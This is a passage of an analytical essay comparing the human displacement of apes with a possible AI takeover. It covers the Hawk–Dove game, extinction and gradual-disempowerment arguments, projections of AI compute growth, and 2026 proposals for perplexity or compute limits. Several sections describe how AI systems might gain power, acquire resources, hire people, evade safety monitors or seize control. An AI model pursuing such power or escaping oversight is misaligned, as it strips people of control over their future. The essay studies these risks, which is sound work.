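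The commenters also disagree about what the threshold was. One proposes the ability to make better weapons than other animals have, while another thinks that shelter and food storage came first and made weapons possible. Others emphasise cooperation and teaching across generations. Speed might also work like a threshold. One commenter imagines being awake for one day a month while everyone else lives as usual, and expects to be overwhelmed by events after a few waking days.

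A further comment questions whether the cleverer side wins at all outside games like chess, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It cites the Hawk–Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 to explain why animals often avoid serious fights. In the standard version, two animals compete for something worth V. Hawks fight and doves retreat. A hawk takes everything from a dove, two doves share, and two hawks fight until one is injured and loses C. If C is greater than V, the population settles at a mixture in which the share of hawks is V/C, or a fifth when V = 2 and C = 10.

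Peaceful behaviour can therefore survive without kindness, because fighting risks harm. In the standard game, both sides can hurt each other equally. But if one side's expected losses from a fight fall below the value of the prize, as they could for a gorilla hunter who acquired a gun, that side gains by fighting. If the game applies to people and machines, people are protected only as long as they can inflict losses on the machines or offer them something worth more than what a conflict would bring.

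### From losing control to extinction

The most prominent recent version of the argument, Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), makes a much stronger claim than Bostrom's remark about gorillas. It argues that building superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, describes the predicted outcome as the end of life on Earth and says the only question that matters about the book is whether this is true.

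Their first chapter, "Humanity's Special Power", deals with intelligence, according to *Resources for Chapter 1* on the book's website. But the AI that worries them would be smarter than humanity collectively, so they are comparing a machine with all of humanity, not just one person. This makes their case less vulnerable to the objection that human power belongs to societies. It also makes the chimpanzee a less exact parallel, since chimpanzees never had a civilisation for people to outmatch.

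The apes provide only limited support for a prediction of human extinction, since all the living species have survived so far. Yudkowsky and Soares need further premises about the machines' goals and capabilities to get from greater ability to extinction. But the apes' survival offers little reassurance, because machines might leave people no refuge and might not care whether people survived.

Critics have attacked the idea of intelligence that such predictions seem to depend on. In *AI Thinks It’s Smart. Chimps May Beg to Differ* (also published by HeraldNet as *Chimps can do something that AI can’t*), Flam (2025) complains that people understand intelligence poorly, yet many claim that machines will enslave or destroy humanity as soon as they have more of it. In the column, the psychologist Alison Gopnik says that people often treat intelligence as a magical substance that some are born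 with. She compares it to nobility, a social construct that mixed up status with good character.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer part of this in *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, where they say that their argument does not need a single scale. They argue that it is silly to call two sisters equals if one is better at one thing and the other is better at two thousand, and that AI systems are improving at an ever-wider range of skills. In *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, they compare people who find intelligence inherently mysterious to the vitalists, who once thought the same of life. Russell rejects a single scale and does not expect machines to overtake people at any one moment.

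Counting skills is better than ranking minds on one line, but it does not show how much power the skills bring. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI accuses Yudkowsky of overstating what intelligence can achieve by itself. The reader cites his 2008 claim that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity by the third frame. This is the most extreme form of the gap view, in which thought replaces almost all observation. Yudkowsky and Soares do not need such a strong claim, because a machine that ran its own experiments could also become dangerous.

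### Intelligence or resources

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, by the researcher Katja Grace, distinguishes two ways machines could take control of the future. They could destroy humanity rapidly through superior technology or strategy, which depends mostly on a gap in ability, or they could gradually accumulate power and resources until people had little influence. The gradual route is much more like the history of the apes, in which people gained control of one forest after another.

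Even then, machines could gain power without people losing it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales asks what would have to be true for the machines' gain to lead to a human loss. Human power in distant cities, for example, made little difference to a chimpanzee until a road or a buyer connected those cities to its forest.

In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and may lack the maturity to use it. In the gorilla comparison, the machines have the power instead. People could gain this power and then lose it to machines if they came to depend on systems they could no longer overrule. But Amodei does not say here whether the power would come from the machines' intelligence or from their number and resources, which is what separates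 the gap view from the scale view.

Hardly anyone in this debate argues from the dates at which apes declined. Flam comes close, saying that people nearly drove chimpanzees extinct, but gives no dates, and "nearly" is an exaggeration because probably more than 300,000 chimpanzees remain. Chapman dates the rise of human power but doesn't ask when it began to harm apes. The omission barely weakens Bostrom's and Russell's point that gorillas depend on people, which is true whether or not gorilla numbers are falling. It matters more to anyone who cites apes as evidence that a more intelligent species soon destroys a less intelligent one, because apes and cognitively modern people coexisted for so long.

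## How much warning the scale view would give about AI

In some forests, apes lived beside cognitively modern people for 40,000 years or more before the apes' fastest known declines. If danger depends on scale, people might hope for a similar interval after machines surpass them in intelligence, and have time to notice the danger. Its length would depend mostly on how fast AI can expand.

### Eleven doublings

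The human population grew from about 5 million at the start of farming, roughly 10,000 years ago, to about 8.3 billion today. That is a 1,660-fold increase, or nearly eleven doublings, each taking more than 900 years on average.

The nearest thing to a census of AI is a count of the chips that run it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Anything that grows g-fold in a year doubles every

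12 × ln 2 / ln g months.

At the 2025 rate, AI computing power therefore doubles every 7.6 months, and eleven doublings take about seven years.

According to newer figures in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the installed stock will eventually slow to match it. The capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year. That measure accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed.

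| What doubles | Growth per year | Doubling time | Eleven doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human population, past 10,000 years | under 0.1% | over 900 years | about 10,000 years |
| AI computing power sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months | about 8 years |
| Installed AI computing power | 3-fold | 7.6 months | about 7 years |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | 5.5 months | about 5 years |

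Much of the harm came late, which the human average does not show. The human population had completed more than eight of its eleven doublings by 1900, before the steepest ape declines, and the rest took about 125 years. At the 2025 rate, AI computing power would complete the same number of remaining doublings in a year and a half. Anyone who waited for unmistakable harm before acting would have very little time left. They might also miss serious early losses, such as orangutans losing most of their range when the world had only a few million people.

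### Why a chip is a poor stand-in for a person

The calculation gives a speed but not a date, because nothing shows that AI today is at the stage people had reached when farming began. If AI is closer to the stage people had reached in 1900, only two or three doublings remain.

Chips don't correspond to individuals either, since a large model may need many chips, while one server can handle many conversations at once. Better software also lets the same hardware do more, so counting chips understates growth in what AI can do. But counting them also overstates the danger, because chips do not reproduce or pursue aims of their own. People buy them and mostly use them for purposes that other people have chosen.

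The order of events may also differ. Humans had their abilities long before their population was large, but AI companies are installing the hardware first. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 processors. A company that trained a superhuman model could start many copies on existing machines almost at once, so there might be hardly any interval between superior ability and large numbers. The copies would still need access to money, machinery and institutions before they could affect much outside the data centres.

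### Energy, money and robots

Eleven more doublings at the 2025 rate would run into physical limits. The chips that The Decoder describes need over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. Eleven doublings would multiply that by 2,048, to more than 20,000 gigawatts, or roughly six times the world's present electricity generation. Even if chips became ten times as efficient, they would need more than half of what the world now generates.

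Cost is as large an obstacle. Epoch AI puts the cost of one Anthropic and Amazon data centre at $35 billion for the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 each. At that price, 2,048 times the January 2026 stock would cost about $1.5 quadrillion, a dozen times the world's yearly economic output. Even if the price fell tenfold, the total would exceed a year's output. The full eleven doublings therefore seem unlikely within seven years unless AI itself makes the economy much larger.

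Five doublings, which would take just over three years, are easier to imagine. If efficiency and prices didn't improve, they would need about 320 gigawatts and $24 trillion, but both are improving. Chips are another constraint because demand already exceeds supply. Construction is less of a constraint, since the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

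Robots could be the slowest part of AI's expansion, because a data centre can't fell a tree or lay a cable, and factories need time to build machines that can. But an AI system with money could pay people to do physical work, much as distant buyers of cocoa and timber changed forests they never visited. A shortage of robots would therefore limit what AI could do without human help, but not necessarily what it could do by hiring people.

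### Crowding out without hostility

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues, describes how AI could harm people without attacking them. The paper argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they depended on people's work and participation. If machines can supply both more cheaply, that dependence weakens, and people could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

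Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, described the economic side in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. At first most people would be better off, because goods and services would become much cheaper. They might live comfortably for a long time while an economy run by machines grew around them. The danger would begin once that economy had doubled enough times to make some basic resource scarce, perhaps land or energy, and people had to compete with machines for it.

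In one of Duvenaud's examples, a small group of people live on an acre of land and take no part in the economy. The same land and energy could run millions of artificial minds, and the rest of society comes to see the group's way of life as a selfish waste. Many apes lost their forests to farmers in a similar way. As in the simple model of hunters and apes, steady growth does little visible damage until it nears a limit.

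The political side has no counterpart among apes. Duvenaud argues that Western states have treated citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed workers and soldiers. A government that no longer needed its citizens would have less reason to put up with strikes and protests, and unemployed people would have more time to protest. Competition with other states would push the government in the same direction whichever party won.

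Duvenaud estimates a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, but he is much less sure of the economic story than one would expect from that estimate. He calls the fate of human property rights one of the fuzzier parts of that story and finds it plausible that people would keep a small share of the wealth forever. In an economy 1,000 times the size of today's, a 0.1% share would equal everything the world now produces. People with that share might have little control over their future and still live well, unless machines bid up the price of land and energy faster than human incomes rose.

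He also doesn't expect the slow process to finish. In the future he considers most likely, people lose some influence gradually and then lose control suddenly, because of a failure to align AI or a faster takeover. Scale would then weaken people's position before a gap in ability decided the outcome.

### The hold that apes lacked

Apes never owned their forests, passed laws or employed the people who displaced them. People start with all these advantages over AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can keep them. New AI methods have to be turned into useful products, and organisations then have to change how they work, which took decades with electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect human institutions to have much control over how fast this happens, and they favour familiar safeguards such as audits, monitoring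 and restricted access.

They also attribute modern people's power over nature more to tools and knowledge than to biology. This is close to the scale view, but they draw the more reassuring conclusion that if power comes from what a system can use and reach, people can keep power by deciding what AI systems may use and reach.

Others who are more worried about AI accept part of this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build AI and of the societies that govern it. He wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is necessary but not enough. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that regulation can redirect a technology by changing what is profitable, though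 he thinks the present race between a few lightly regulated companies invites the worst outcomes.

In reply to the normal-technology school, OpenAI accepts that AI at around today's level may spread like the printing press or the internet, with time for society to adapt, but it treats superintelligence as a separate case. This leaves open how anyone would recognise when AI had moved from the first case to the second.

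Duvenaud replies that ownership can come to matter less. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet most of the new wealth went to others. Kings who had held absolute power became figureheads. These examples show loss of control more clearly than they show harm. By Duvenaud's account, the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer, and they lost their position to other people, who shared their laws and basic needs.

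Human holds on AI are therefore real, but several of them depend on people remaining useful as workers, taxpayers or customers.

### What to watch

Computing power is the easiest sign of AI's expansion to track, since Epoch AI can monitor large data centres through satellite images and building permits. But ape losses seem to have followed roads and buyers more closely than the number of people nearby. For AI, the equivalent of roads and buyers would be how much systems can do without a person's approval, such as spending money, hiring workers or running a power station.

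Another useful measure is the share of AI's work that serves other AI systems rather than human customers, because people have less influence over a business that doesn't need them to buy anything. Rising prices for electricity or land near data centres would be early evidence of competition for basic resources. A government that collected most of its taxes from AI companies would depend less on its citizens' work. None of these signs has an agreed danger level, and the people measuring them would have to agree on one before the last few doublings.

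### Limiting ability or limiting scale

The two views recommend different limits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Their reason is that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This is almost purely the gap view, because a single system could be dangerous however few chips it used.

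OpenAI suggests perplexity as the measure, following a proposal by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, called a token. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the tokens that actually came next, its loss is the average of −ln p, and its perplexity is e raised to that loss. Better predictions give a lower perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a perplexity of 2.

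Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's plan for developers to stop at a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token and makes a simple comparison misleading. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, concludes that the proposal amounts to no limits.

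The most detailed objections came four days later from Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but notes that loss covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

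Kaplan also warns that such a limit could push companies towards smaller pretrained models with heavier and possibly less safe reinforcement learning. A perplexity limit might still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared models that anyone can download and found that capability at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier. Ivanov doubts that the same can be assumed of the leading companies' models, but if it is true of them, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

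Kaplan would instead combine a capability score, tests of whether models can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. The first two still concern what a model can do. The third is closer to the scale view because it would track how AI helps produce more AI, as human numbers and knowledge once helped each other grow.

A cap on computing power can serve either view, depending on what it covers. A cap on the computing used to train one model limits ability indirectly, and better methods weaken it. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The largest training run Epoch AI lists used about five times that many. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from the evaluation group METR who prefers perplexity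 to computing power for this reason.

A cap on the total computing power that a company or country may run would limit scale directly. Governments could enforce it more easily than a limit on ability, because chips are physical objects and about 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States. But the cap would also restrict harmless uses, and it wouldn't stop one exceptionally able system from doing damage within it. Limits on deployment could instead restrict how many copies of a system run at once, or keep AI out of certain decisions, while leaving the rest of the economy free to use it.

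OpenAI wants nearly the opposite for existing systems. It has said that AI at around today's level "should diffuse everywhere", with little extra regulation for most developers. On the gap view, this is consistent with strict limits on superintelligence, but on the scale view it leaves out the main danger. Systems no more capable than today's could still become numerous and hard to do without. Similarly, a limit on inborn human ability 40,000 years ago would not have kept shotguns or logging roads out of the apes' forests.

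Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that people who want to "pace" AI have not agreed on what that means, and the steps taken so far show the problem. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Both measures slow growth in ability at one company, while the world's AI computing power grows by about 13% in six weeks at the 2025 rate.
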